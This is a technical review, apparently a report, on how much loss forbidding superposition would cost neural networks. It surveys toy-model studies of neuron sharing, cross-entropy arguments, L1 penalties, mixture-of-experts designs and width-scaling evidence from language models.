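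They then trained networks with 100 features, 40 neurons and importances of 0.8^i. Without superposition, 40 neurons can compute |x_i| for only 20 features. The target |x_i| has the same distribution as a feature in the storage model, so each dropped feature again adds I_i(p/3 − p²/4) to the loss. But the first 20 features carry 98.8% of the total importance. Forbidding superposition can therefore add at most 1.2% of the loss of a network that computes nothing, whereas the limit would be 80% if all features were equally important (own calculations). The experiment shows how networks share neurons, but sharing could reduce the loss only slightly.

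Each neuron served a single feature when features were common. As features became rarer, the networks handled more of them than their neurons could serve separately. Neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while some others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for one or more others.

Sharing a neuron is harder here than sharing a dimension was in the storage model, where the sign of h showed which of two opposite features was active. A neuron that computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2) is positive when x_1 is positive or x_2 is negative, and its value doesn't show which. With zero biases and only one feature active at a time, such a neuron cannot reduce the squared error by more than a neuron dedicated to one of the two cases (own calculation).

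The trained networks got around this with a pattern that Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition with inhibition. One neuron reads its two features with weights of 2 and −1/2, and its output weights are the reciprocals, 1/2 and 2. If x_2 = −t and x_1 = 0, the neuron's value is t/2. The second output correctly receives t, and the first receives only t/4. If x_1 = t and x_2 = 0, the neuron's value is 2t. The first output is correct, but the second receives 4t instead of 0 (own calculation). A second neuron, which also responds to x_1, subtracts enough from the second output to make the total zero or negative, and the output ReLU turns it into zero. In effect, the network concentrates the interference in one direction and then cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found two instances of this pattern in the network they analyzed, along with a few weights they could not fully explain.

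An artificial case shows how far such cancellation could go. If no two features are ever active together, six neurons can compute the absolute values of any number of features exactly. Three neurons handle positive values and three handle negative ones, and within each group the features' directions lie on the surface of a cone. Each direction has a set of read-out weights that gives a positive result for that direction and negative results for all the others. The output ReLU then removes the negative results (own construction). The read-out weights grow roughly as n², where n is the number of features, so the errors can be very large when two features are active together. Still, for any fixed number of features, the loss ratio can grow without limit as features become rarer, as it did for storage.

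### Computing 100 functions with 50 neurons

This construction needs the ReLU on the output. Without that ReLU, sharing neurons may not reduce squared error at all, as a dispute over another toy model illustrates. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition.

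Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network embedded its features in random, slightly overlapping directions and added the input back to its output. This was equivalent to training on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes a little of each feature into the targets of the others. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the network no longer did better than the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with M returned to the simple solution's loss as soon as they continued training it without M. Shi and colleagues note that the results come from single training runs without error bars.

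The rank argument from the storage model explains why the advantage vanished (own inference). When each input has a single active feature of positive value, the 100 desired outputs form an identity matrix. Without an output ReLU, the network's outputs form a matrix of rank at most 50, so the squared error is at least 50, in units of the feature's mean square. Computing half of the functions and ignoring the others reaches this minimum, so forbidding superposition adds almost nothing to the squared error in this model when features are rare. Once M is part of the target, some output directions matter more than others, and the network can use its 50 neurons for those. Bhagat and colleagues indeed found that the neurons' weights lay mostly within the top 50 directions of the mixed target.

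The result depends on squaring the errors. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained the network without M to minimize the average fourth power of the error, with two features active on average (p = 0.02). Under squared error, the network again computed half of the functions and ignored the rest, but under the fourth power it computed all 100 about equally well. The simple solution's loss was about 28 times as high as the trained network's, and adding a constant offset to the ignored outputs lowered this only to about 26 times. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to a similar even spread of errors, with little variation across ten runs.

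In these networks, each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 features. The output weights identify the feature from its combination. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations of one feature onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the largest output switched from the first feature to the second.

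The fourth-power loss favours this solution because it penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones. Shi and colleagues report that the network's outputs reach about 81% of their true values on average. At that figure, the rank limit implies that when only one feature is active and positive, the total squared error is at least 38% higher than for the simple solution (own calculation). But most of that error is spread over the 99 other outputs, and small errors become negligible when raised to the fourth power. Forbidding shared neurons therefore multiplies the fourth-power loss by about 26 but causes essentially no increase in squared error.

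### Limits on sharing neurons

Even when the loss favours sharing, computing seems to need many more neurons than storing. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves bounds for tasks such as finding which of many chosen pairs of features are both active. Storing n sparse features can take as few as order log n neurons, but computing n features takes at least order √(n log n), so m neurons can compute at most order m²/log m features. The paper also constructs networks that come close to this limit.

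The bounds allow superposition to save many neurons, because a network without it needs at least one neuron per computed feature. For 10,000 features, √(n log n) is about 300 (own calculation), though the theorem does not specify the constant factor. Shi and colleagues point out that the lower bound applies to a design that can perform any task in a large family when given suitable weights. A single task with a regular structure can need fewer neurons. The bound also assumes a fixed number of layers and limited precision for each weight, so it does not conflict with the six-neuron construction, whose weights need more precision as n grows.

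### Monosemantic neurons at the same loss

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022), the earliest of these computation studies after the 2022 paper, seems at first to show that neurons can be monosemantic without worsening performance. It uses networks whose input is already in superposition. A fixed random matrix compresses N = 512 features into d = 64 dimensions, and the network passes these 64 numbers through k ReLU neurons with biases, followed by a linear read-out. Each feature fires with probability p = 1/64 and takes values in [0,1], so eight features are active on average. The loss is the squared error summed over outputs.

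Jermyn and colleagues used three tasks. The decoder has to recover all 512 features. The re-projector has to output a different random 64-dimensional compression of the same features. The absolute-value task starts from the difference between two independent feature vectors and requires the absolute value of each entry. On average, about 16 entries of this difference are non-zero (own calculation). To measure monosemanticity, they activated one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

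On the decoder task with 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached practically the same loss but represented the features very differently. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. The same happened when feature frequencies followed a power law, p_i ∝ 1/i^1.1. On the absolute-value task with 2,048 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses.

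The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. As in the storage model, a negative bias filters out weak interference. In one decoder, the monosemantic neurons responded only once their feature exceeded about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, this threshold fell to about 0.3, because interference was less common. When a feature had two neurons, the second was not redundant, because it let the output rise steeply at medium strengths and then follow the true value more closely at high ones.

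Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training. They started all biases near −1, low enough to keep every neuron inactive, and let weight decay slowly raise them until neurons began to fire. They turned the decay off for the second half of training so it would not affect the final solution. Decoders trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was similar to before. The method also worked for the re-projector, but for the absolute-value task it also needed a high learning rate or slower decay.

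Some polysemantic neurons always remained. There were 33 with a 32-dimensional input, 65 with 64 dimensions and 130 with 128. Together they added a slightly sloped line to every output. This lowers the error because even a weak signal might come from a real feature, so the best estimate is not quite zero. With a d-dimensional input, this linear correction can use at most d independent directions, which explains why about d neurons were enough.

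Monosemantic solutions also disappeared when too many features were active at once. Jermyn and colleagues put the limit near p = d/N (1/8 for their networks), where the average number of active features equals the number of input dimensions. Monosemanticity peaked around p = 1/32, then declined gradually and had almost vanished by p = 1/4. The storage model's critical width formula, E log(n/E), reaches 64 dimensions at p ≈ 0.038, close to where the decline began (own calculation). The two models have different decoders, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but in both cases interference becomes too strong to filter out.

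These results do not show that superposition can be forbidden without loss. First, the input stayed in superposition. Every network in the comparison received 512 features in 64 dimensions, with the same interference. An input limited to orthogonal directions would have held only 64 of those features and lost the rest. Second, the networks had more neurons than features. Each feature could have its own neuron without any being dropped, so the constraint that causes the loss in the other models was absent.

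With 16 to 128 neurons, decoders that started with negative biases showed no visible difference in loss from the others. With 256 to 512 neurons their losses were slightly higher, and above 512 the more monosemantic networks did slightly better. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemantic neurons compensate for having too few neurons. However, these small differences do not measure how much a full ban on polysemantic neurons would raise the loss, because even the more monosemantic networks kept some. The decoder also has a linear read-out and a squared-error loss, the combination under which the 50-neuron network gained nothing by sharing neurons between features. Whether monosemantic neurons add little to the loss when neurons are scarce may therefore depend on the loss function.

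### Cross-entropy

Language models are trained on cross-entropy loss rather than squared error. They assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually followed. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) argues that cross-entropy loss favours polysemantic neurons even when superposition is impossible.

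Their argument comes partly from failed experiments. They tried to train networks without superposition by making neurons fire rarely, and in the extreme case only one neuron could fire at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features. To illustrate why, they describe a single neuron that is either on or off and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token.

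The example works for any number K of equally likely tokens. Suppose the neuron fires for only one of them. The model then predicts that token with certainty when the neuron is on, and spreads its probability over the other K − 1 when it is off. The average loss is

(K − 1) ln(K − 1) / K

If the neuron fires for two tokens, the model has to guess between those two when it is on and between K − 2 when it is off:

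[2 ln 2 + (K − 2) ln(K − 2)] / K

The two losses are equal at K = 3, and the second is lower for every larger K. In general, the neuron reduces the loss by the information in its on/off state, which is greatest when the neuron is on half the time.

| Tokens K | Loss without the neuron | Neuron marks one token | Neuron marks two | Neuron marks half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.824 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
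| 10 | 2.303 | 1.978 | 1.802 | 1.609 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 4.549 | 4.507 | 3.912 |

*Losses in nats. The case K = 4 is from Bricken and colleagues, except for the loss without the neuron. The rest are own calculations.*

With 100 tokens, a monosemantic neuron lowers the loss by only 0.06 nats, compared with 0.69 for a neuron that marks 50 tokens. Penalizing activity makes the monosemantic neuron the best option only if the penalty is between 4.2 and 5.6 nats per firing. With a smaller penalty, it is better for the neuron to mark at least two tokens, and with a larger one, it is better for it never to fire (own calculation).

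The difference can be larger with many neurons. With 1,000 equally likely tokens and 99 neurons, at most one of which may fire at a time, the loss is 6.13 nats if each neuron marks one token, because the other 901 tokens are indistinguishable. The loss falls to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if each neuron marks ten different tokens and no neuron fires for the remaining ten (own calculation).

Squared error doesn't create this preference. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the model's output and a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Within a group of s indistinguishable tokens, the best prediction is 1/s for each, which gives an error of 1 − 1/s. Averaged over all K tokens, the loss with one neuron is (K − 2)/K, however many tokens the neuron marks (own calculation). Bricken and colleagues also note that squared error can give both kinds of neuron the same loss and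 sometimes favours the monosemantic one. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, squared error is lowest when the neuron marks only the most common token, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when the neuron is on half the time, as when it marks both the most common and the rarest token (own calculation).

Whether this counts as a drawback of forbidding superposition depends on what one calls a feature. If each token's feature must have its own direction, two features can't share a neuron in this way, and the network is left with the higher loss. But one could also treat "token A or token B" as a single feature. Bricken and colleagues describe the network in that case as having no superposition, so forbidding it wouldn't raise the loss, although the neurons would be no easier to interpret. They concluded that architectural changes alone could not make language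 models fully monosemantic, and turned to methods that extract features after training.

The example also understates how much sharing could help, because it restricts the neuron to two states. If the neuron can take the values 1 to K, a model can give token k the score c(2kh − k²), where h is the neuron's value and c is a positive constant. The token whose number equals h scores highest, and as c grows, its predicted probability approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero (own calculation). One neuron would then be enough for all 100 tokens, whereas a monosemantic neuron would leave a loss of 4.55 nats. This works only if the tokens are mutually exclusive and the neuron is precise enough to represent 100 distinct levels.

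## Can superposition be reduced cheaply, or paid for with more neurons?

So far, this report has compared unrestricted superposition with none. A designer who wants an interpretable network could instead reduce superposition somewhat, or give features more neurons and save resources elsewhere, for example by running only the neurons that an input needs.

### What an L1 penalty removes

Elhage and colleagues write that superposition is easy to remove from their toy models, at the price of a higher loss. Their L1 penalty adds this term to the training loss:

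λ‖h‖₁ = λ Σ_k |h_k|

This penalizes large hidden activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance, especially features whose directions don't line up with a neuron. They give no numbers, but the threshold for rare features is easy to derive (own calculation).

Suppose a feature of importance I has a neuron to itself and a direction of length w. When the feature has value x, the network outputs w²x and incurs a penalty of λwx. Per appearance, storing the feature costs I(1 − w²)²/3 + λw/2 on average, while dropping it costs about I/3. Some value of w makes storing cheaper only if

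I > 1.38λ

The firing probability p cancels because the error and the penalty both arise only when the feature is active. The L1 penalty therefore removes unimportant features no matter how often they fire, whereas the best orthogonal arrangement ranks rare features by importance times firing probability, pI. Weight decay, which Liu and colleagues used to tune superposition, comes closer to that ranking. With a penalty of γ times the sum of squared weights, the model keeps a rare feature if pI > 1.5γ (own calculation).

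The threshold also depends on how a feature's direction aligns with the neurons. If the direction is spread evenly over two neurons instead of lying along one, the L1 penalty is √2 times as large for the same length, which raises the importance the feature needs to remain represented by the same factor.

The penalty also weakens the features that remain. At the threshold, the network reconstructs a feature at two thirds of its true value. In the earlier series with 20 features, five dimensions and importances of 0.7^i, a penalty just strong enough to remove the sixth feature leaves the loss about 5% above L_orth when features are rare (own calculation).

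A more serious problem is that the penalty doesn't act directly on overlap. Two features stored in opposite directions on one neuron incur the same penalty each time one appears as they would with a neuron each. If they are rare and equally important, a weak penalty leaves the pair unchanged and a strong one removes both features, with only a narrow range in between (own inference). An L1 penalty can therefore remove superposition when features differ in importance, but it isn't a general substitute for the orthogonality constraint.

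In networks that perform a computation, Jermyn and colleagues found that too strong an L1 penalty raised the task loss, while too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic. Starting with negative biases gave about as much monosemanticity as the best L1 setting, with a similar or slightly lower loss. The starting bias affects only which of the available solutions training reaches, whereas the penalty changes which solution is best.

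### Is a small reduction almost free?

Elhage and colleagues also argue that it should be possible to remove a little superposition with essentially no effect on performance. Training settles on the amount of superposition that minimizes the loss. The slope of the loss is zero at that point, so a slight reduction in superposition changes the loss very little.

This is correct for small enough steps, but it doesn't tell us how small they must be. We can test it on two equally important features in one dimension, with tied weights and zero bias. Shorten the second direction, so that W = [1, −t]. The squared overlap is then t², and the loss is

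L(t) = p(1 − p)(1 − t²)²/3 + p²(1/3 + t²/3 − 5t³/12 + t⁵/12)

The first term is new and arises because the network now outputs t²x_2 instead of x_2 when the second feature is active alone. The second term comes from collisions.

| t | Reduction in squared overlap | Loss | Added loss | Loss relative to t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.000033 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.985 | 3% | 0.000037 | 0.000003 | 1.1 |
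| 0.9 | 19% | 0.000154 | 0.00012 | 4.6 |
| 0.707 | 50% | 0.00086 | 0.00083 | 26 |
| Second feature dropped | 100% | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 99 |

*Own calculations for p = 0.01. In the last row, the bias supplies the mean of the dropped feature.*

Cutting the squared overlap by 19% adds less than 4% of the loss that a full ban would add, but it still multiplies the loss by 4.6. The loss is nearly flat only in a narrow range around its minimum, because the error on lone features is proportional to p while the loss at the minimum is proportional to p². If we accept a 10% increase in loss, we can reduce the squared overlap by about 9% at p = 0.1 but only 3% at p = 0.01 (own calculation). The same percentage increase in loss therefore allows a smaller reduction at low p, where superposition helps most.

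This extra loss comes from tying the weights. With a separate read-out weight of −1/t for the second feature, the network again reconstructs that feature exactly when it appears alone, and the loss is slightly lower at t = 0.9 than at t = 1 (own calculation). But it's hard to say that superposition has decreased, since both features still share one dimension. This test doesn't cover wider layers, where a network could also turn directions away from each other without shortening them.

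Elhage and colleagues are also hopeful because the transitions in their toy models are abrupt. If superposition is a separate phase, there is a regime without any, and training might push a network into that regime. This makes full removal plausible, but on unchanged data the loss would still be at least L_orth. The researchers add that even a poorly performing network without superposition would be useful for research, because its features would be known.

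### Paying for computation instead of neurons

The predicted loss from forbidding superposition depends on treating the number of neurons as fixed. Elhage and colleagues argue that the real constraint is computation. Ordinary networks evaluate every neuron on every input, so adding neurons adds computation. Yet most dedicated neurons wouldn't be needed on most inputs. A neuron for German text, for instance, isn't needed on French text.

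If inactive neurons used no resources, one could split a polysemantic neuron into dedicated neurons, one per feature, each active only when its feature is present. The number of activations would stay the same except on inputs where several of the features occur together, and on those inputs the shared neuron would have had interference anyway.

When an opposite pair of features shares a neuron, that neuron is active on a fraction 2p − p² of inputs. Two dedicated neurons average 2p activations per input in total. At p = 0.01, splitting the pair requires 0.5% more activations and removes the entire loss (own calculation).

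Elhage and colleagues (2022) mention preliminary comparisons of "loss reduction per activation frequency" in which superposition did not seem optimal, although it became as good as dedicated dimensions asymptotically. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no protocol or numerical results for these comparisons.

The two-feature model behaves the same way (own calculation). Compared with a network that stores nothing and outputs each feature's mean, a dedicated neuron lowers the loss by 1/3 − p/4 per activation. An opposite pair lowers it by (2/3 − 5p/6)/(2 − p), which is 20% less at p = 0.5 and 0.4% less at p = 0.1. If the comparison network outputs zero instead of the means, the two reductions are equal at every p. Either way, superposition has no advantage per activation in this model.

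Elhage and colleagues call this limit "likely too optimistic". Dedicated neurons still take up memory, and a network has to identify the neurons relevant to an input before it can skip the rest.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

A network can have more neurons without having more non-zero weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) replaced each neuron with several sub-neurons and divided its input connections among them. They then removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of non-zero weights the same.

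In one task, the network received eight groups of four yes/no inputs and had to decide whether any group was all yeses. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. With 16 neurons and the same number of weights, accuracy was 99.4% when each group's inputs were kept together and 88.7% when the inputs were split at random.

Even a random split helps because two groups collide in a sub-neuron only if all eight of their inputs reach it. Halving the connections makes this about 2⁸ times less likely for each sub-neuron, but there are twice as many sub-neurons as original neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128 (own calculation from their formula).

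The relative gains were generally larger with fewer neurons for the same number of groups. In networks that started with eight neurons, the gains levelled off beyond about 16 groups. Wider networks with the same number of weights also classified images better. Kong and colleagues measured accuracy, and their wider networks could still have superposition, so these results don't give an equal-loss width. But they suggest that a shortage of neurons can hurt performance even when the number of weights is fixed.

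### Mixture-of-experts toy models

A mixture-of-experts network comes closer to computing only the active neurons. It divides its neurons into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which experts run on each input. Superposition and mixtures of experts both exploit the fact that features are active more rarely than neurons, so Elhage and colleagues predicted that these networks would have less superposition.

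Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction, but *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* examines it in the storage model. Each expert has its own W and biases, and the output is a weighted average of the active experts' reconstructions. Activations lie in [0,1]. The main experiment stores 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions, either in one ordinary ("dense") layer or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

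The dense network represented the most features per dimension, while the mixtures stayed near one. This matched the prediction about superposition, but the dense network also had a lower loss at every sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed with more experts. This comparison doesn't support the paper's suggestion that mixtures may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance".

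The comparison is also demanding, because the mixtures used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on any one input (own calculation). The paper's smaller experiments instead fix the number of active dimensions, with two or three features and one active expert. In these experiments, adding experts lowered the average loss but made the results more variable. Each added expert also brought more dimensions, so the lower loss doesn't show that less superposition was better in itself.

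The loss also depends on how the router divides the inputs. With two features and three one-dimensional experts, the loss was 0.08 when every input went to the same expert. It fell to 0.025 when one expert handled inputs with only the first feature active, another handled those with only the second, and the third handled those with both. With this division, the choice of expert carries information about which features are active.

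The trend with the number of experts is less certain than the difference from the dense network. The formula for features per dimension weights each expert by how often the router uses it, then divides by the number of active experts. But the paper also describes these weights as average shares of the output, which add up to 1. If the calculation used those shares, the division would understate superposition by a factor of two with 10 experts and five with 20 (own calculation). The network with four experts isn't affected, because only one is active at a time.

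Superposition also remained within the experts. In another experiment with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, 461 of 1,000 trained experts represented no feature monosemantically. On average, each expert represented about 0.7 features monosemantically (own calculation).

In principle, a mixture of experts could avoid superposition without any loss. For cases where the number of features active together never exceeds a fixed limit, the paper proposes giving each possible combination its own expert. With 100 features and at most two active, that takes 4,950 experts of two dimensions each. A dense layer could store all the features orthogonally in 100 dimensions (own calculation), so this design uses far more neurons to save computation. A mixture of 100 one-dimensional experts, one per feature, would also work if the router selected two at a time (own construction).

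Both designs need a router that can detect which features are active. In the toy model, the router receives the original, uncompressed input. In a language model, it receives the output of a hidden layer that may already have superposition, so interference could make it select the wrong experts (own inference).

### Experts in language models

Mixture-of-experts language models offer some evidence on the prediction. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 language models, some dense and some mixture-of-experts, in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code, from 1 to 64 neurons. A single neuron was often enough in an expert but not in a dense layer, and the difference was larger in models that ran a smaller share of their experts for each token. The neurons in OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion parameters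 per token, were less polysemantic by this test than those in a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters.

But the test may favour experts. Herbst and colleagues looked for the best result across all experts and layers, and tested each expert only on tokens the router sent it. Having more neurons to search and a narrower range of inputs both make it easier to find a neuron that appears to detect one concept (own inference). Concentrating a concept in one neuron is also not the same as making feature directions orthogonal.

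In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what the inputs sent to the same expert have in common. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into candidate features, and grouped these features by meaning into about 50 clusters. For each expert, the 20 features that best predicted its use came from 11.3 clusters on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. They would all come from 1 cluster if they shared a single theme, and from about 16.6 if they were chosen at random.

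Lasy and colleagues use reasoning from the toy models to explain this. Unrelated features are rarely active together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. The training rule that spreads tokens evenly over experts could also explain the result. An expert could still have separate neurons for its unrelated features, so the result is compatible with neurons being less polysemantic. It fits less well with Herbst and colleagues' view that each expert performs one narrow task. Neither study measures how much loss a model would have if its experts had no superposition at all.

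## Do the predictions hold for language models?

The toy results apply to language models only if three claims hold: language models use superposition, their loss falls with width as it does in toy models with superposition, and forbidding superposition raises their loss by about as much as the toy models predict. Each claim needs its own evidence. A language model could store features in overlapping directions while something else, such as its number of layers, limited its loss. Even if the loss of ordinary models fell exactly as 1/m, we would still need to know the loss of a model without superposition to test the third claim.

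### Overlap in the output layer

Liu and colleagues looked for superposition in the last layer of a language model, the language model head. This layer is a matrix with one row of m numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the model's final hidden state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature, which they call a "naive mapping", so the number of features n is the size of the vocabulary and the rows are the directions W_i.

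Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). Every token had a row of non-zero length, and there were many more tokens than dimensions, so the rows had to overlap. After the rows were scaled to length 1, the average squared overlap between them was roughly 1/m. The data were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

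The rows passed this test, as we should expect. A token with a row of zeros would get the same score regardless of the text, so the model could not learn when to use it. Once every token has a direction, some directions must overlap because there are more tokens than dimensions.

Random directions would also give a value of 1/m. For 50,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the average squared overlap is 0.000244, and the Welch bound, the minimum possible, is only 8% lower at 0.000224 (own calculation). The measurement therefore suggests that token directions spread over the whole space instead of crowding into a few dimensions, but it can't distinguish a learned arrangement from a random one. Liu and colleagues also compared how much the squared overlaps varied in their toy models, and those of the more frequent features usually varied less than those of random directions. The same comparison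 would be more informative for language models too.

A more basic problem is that tokens may not be the right features. Suppose a layer has m orthogonal features, one per neuron, and each token is a random combination of them, with every feature either positive or negative. The average squared overlap between token directions is then exactly 1/m, even though the features themselves do not overlap (own calculation). Real tokens plausibly share properties in this way. For example, "dog" and "dogs" share a meaning but differ in number.

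Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are a rough stand-in, and suggest that the vocabulary size may be a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. This addresses the concern that there are more features than tokens, but tokens could also be combinations of a smaller number of features. We need evidence from the hidden layers to settle whether they are.

### Superposition in the hidden layers

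Some of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into candidate features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) report in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that Anthropic extracted millions of interpretable features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that OpenAI got similar results with GPT-4. Changing activations along these features' directions predictably alters the models' behaviour, which suggests that at least some of the features matter to the computation.

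However, the experimenter chooses how many features an autoencoder can extract. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can score well even if it splits one of the network's features into several. They also cite work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The number of extracted features is therefore not a reliable count of the features a model uses.

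Bereska and colleagues tried to measure the amount of superposition in a way that depends less on this choice. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculate each extracted feature's share of the total activity, s_i. They then take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ_i s_i ln s_i)

F is the effective number of features. If 100 features are equally active, F is 100, and if one of them accounts for nearly all the activity, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. Bereska and colleagues interpret a value above 1 to mean that the layer represents more features than it could without interference.

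In toy models, where the true answer is known, the measure of effective features per neuron correlated with it at 0.94. Bereska and colleagues also found that the measure stabilized as they enlarged the autoencoder, if they chose the sparsity penalty appropriately. Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks had at most about one effective feature per neuron, probably because their inputs were not sparse. This fits the toy models' prediction. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the number peaked in the early MLP layers (the neuron layers between attention layers) and then declined.

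These results are evidence that superposition varies with the task and the layer, but the measure differs from the toy models' definition of superposition. Features that are rarely active add little to F even if the layer stores them well. If the activity of the i-th most active feature is proportional to 1/i, 50,000 features give an F of only about 1,900 (own calculation). A layer of 4,096 dimensions that stored all of them would have a value of 0.47, which would count as no superposition even though the layer held 12 times as many features as dimensions.

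For the same reason, F is not the equal-loss width. An orthogonal layer with 1,900 dimensions would leave out about 29% of the occurrences of these features (own calculation). Since F can't exceed the number of active features, a value above 1 implies more extracted features than neurons. Superposition is still possible when the value is below 1.

It therefore seems likely that language models use superposition. The evidence is much weaker on how many features they store, and that number affects how much forbidding superposition would raise the loss.

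### Does the loss fall in inverse proportion to width?

The 1/m law came from a model trained on squared error, whereas language models minimize cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues argue that this shouldn't change the exponent. Suppose the final hidden state has length 1 and points exactly along the direction of the correct token i. The loss is then

L = ln[1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(W_i·W_j/‖W_i‖ − ‖W_i‖)]

If the overlaps are small, we can expand the exponential. The terms proportional to the overlaps themselves largely cancel because some overlaps are positive and others negative. Liu and colleagues attribute what remains of them to correlations in language, which do not depend on the width. The main term that does depend on it is

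L_width ≈ ½ e^(−‖W_i‖) Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j/‖W_i‖)²

This is proportional to the squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m if the lengths of the token vectors stay the same as models get wider. Liu and colleagues found that the average length depended little on model size.

The argument predicts an exponent but not the size of the loss, which depends strongly on the vectors' length. If all token vectors have the same length, shortening them from 12 to 11 more than doubles L_width (own calculation). The argument also assumes that the earlier layers have already pointed the hidden state at the right token, so it leaves out any error in computing that state.

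To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues evaluated models from the same four families on samples from four text collections: WikiText-103, the Pile, C4 and BookCorpus. Within a family and a collection, the loss was close to a straight line when plotted against 1/m. They then fitted all the losses together with the formula

L = C/m^β + L_other

The constant C and the width exponent β were the same for all models. L_other had a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, to account for the uncertainty of language itself and for other differences unrelated to model size. The fitted value of β was 0.91 ± 0.04.

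The estimate of the exponent for Chinchilla, a family of language models from 2022, is indirect. The number of parameters grew as m^2.52, and an earlier analysis had found that the size-dependent loss fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.35. Multiplying 2.52 by 0.35 gives an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both exponents are about two standard errors below 1, but the practical difference is small. Doubling the width reduces the size-dependent part of the loss by 47% at an exponent of 0.91, compared with 50% at an exponent of 1 (own calculation).

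If the features are 50,000 tokens with frequencies falling as 1/i, the toy law for networks without superposition predicts that the loss from dropped features falls only 2.5-fold between widths of 512 and 8,192, an average exponent of 0.34. The measured exponent of 0.91 implies a 12-fold fall (own calculation). If tokens are the right features, ordinary language models therefore follow the law for superposition much more closely than the law without it.

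### Depth grows along with width

Wider language models usually have more layers too, so a fit that uses only width may attribute the effect of depth to width. Liu and colleagues anticipated this objection and suggested that the size-dependent loss is the sum of two parts, one limited by width and the other by depth. A designer who chooses the best shape for a given number of parameters would balance the two, so both parts should shrink at similar rates. If the width-limited part is much larger, it alone determines the exponent. In either case, they argue, superposition should produce a measured exponent near 1.

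The reply shows that the measurement is compatible with superposition, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. If depth alone limited the loss, with the loss proportional to 1/ℓ for ℓ layers, the loss would also fall as 1/m with width m, provided designers always increased depth in proportion to width (own inference).

Later work by the same group fits the two parts separately. The slides for Liu and colleagues' conference talk give a width exponent of 0.98 and a depth exponent of 1.15. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports a width exponent of 0.96 ± 0.08 in one version of its fit, which leaves two layers out of the depth count because the first and last layers may behave differently from the rest. Both width exponents are closer to 1 than those from the fits without depth.

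The difference is about what we would expect. *Inverse Depth Scaling* finds that in most actual models the number of layers ℓ grows roughly as m^0.67, so a loss proportional to 1/ℓ falls as m^−0.67. If width accounts for two thirds of the size-dependent loss and depth for one third, then by our calculation the combined loss falls with an exponent of about 0.89, close to the original 0.91 and 0.88.

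The split of two thirds to one third comes from *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), a position paper by two of the original researchers. A language model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If its size-dependent loss is c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ, then for a fixed number of parameters the loss is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term. The ratio of width to depth is then c_m/(2c_ℓ), which Liu and Gore estimate at about 64 for Chinchilla.

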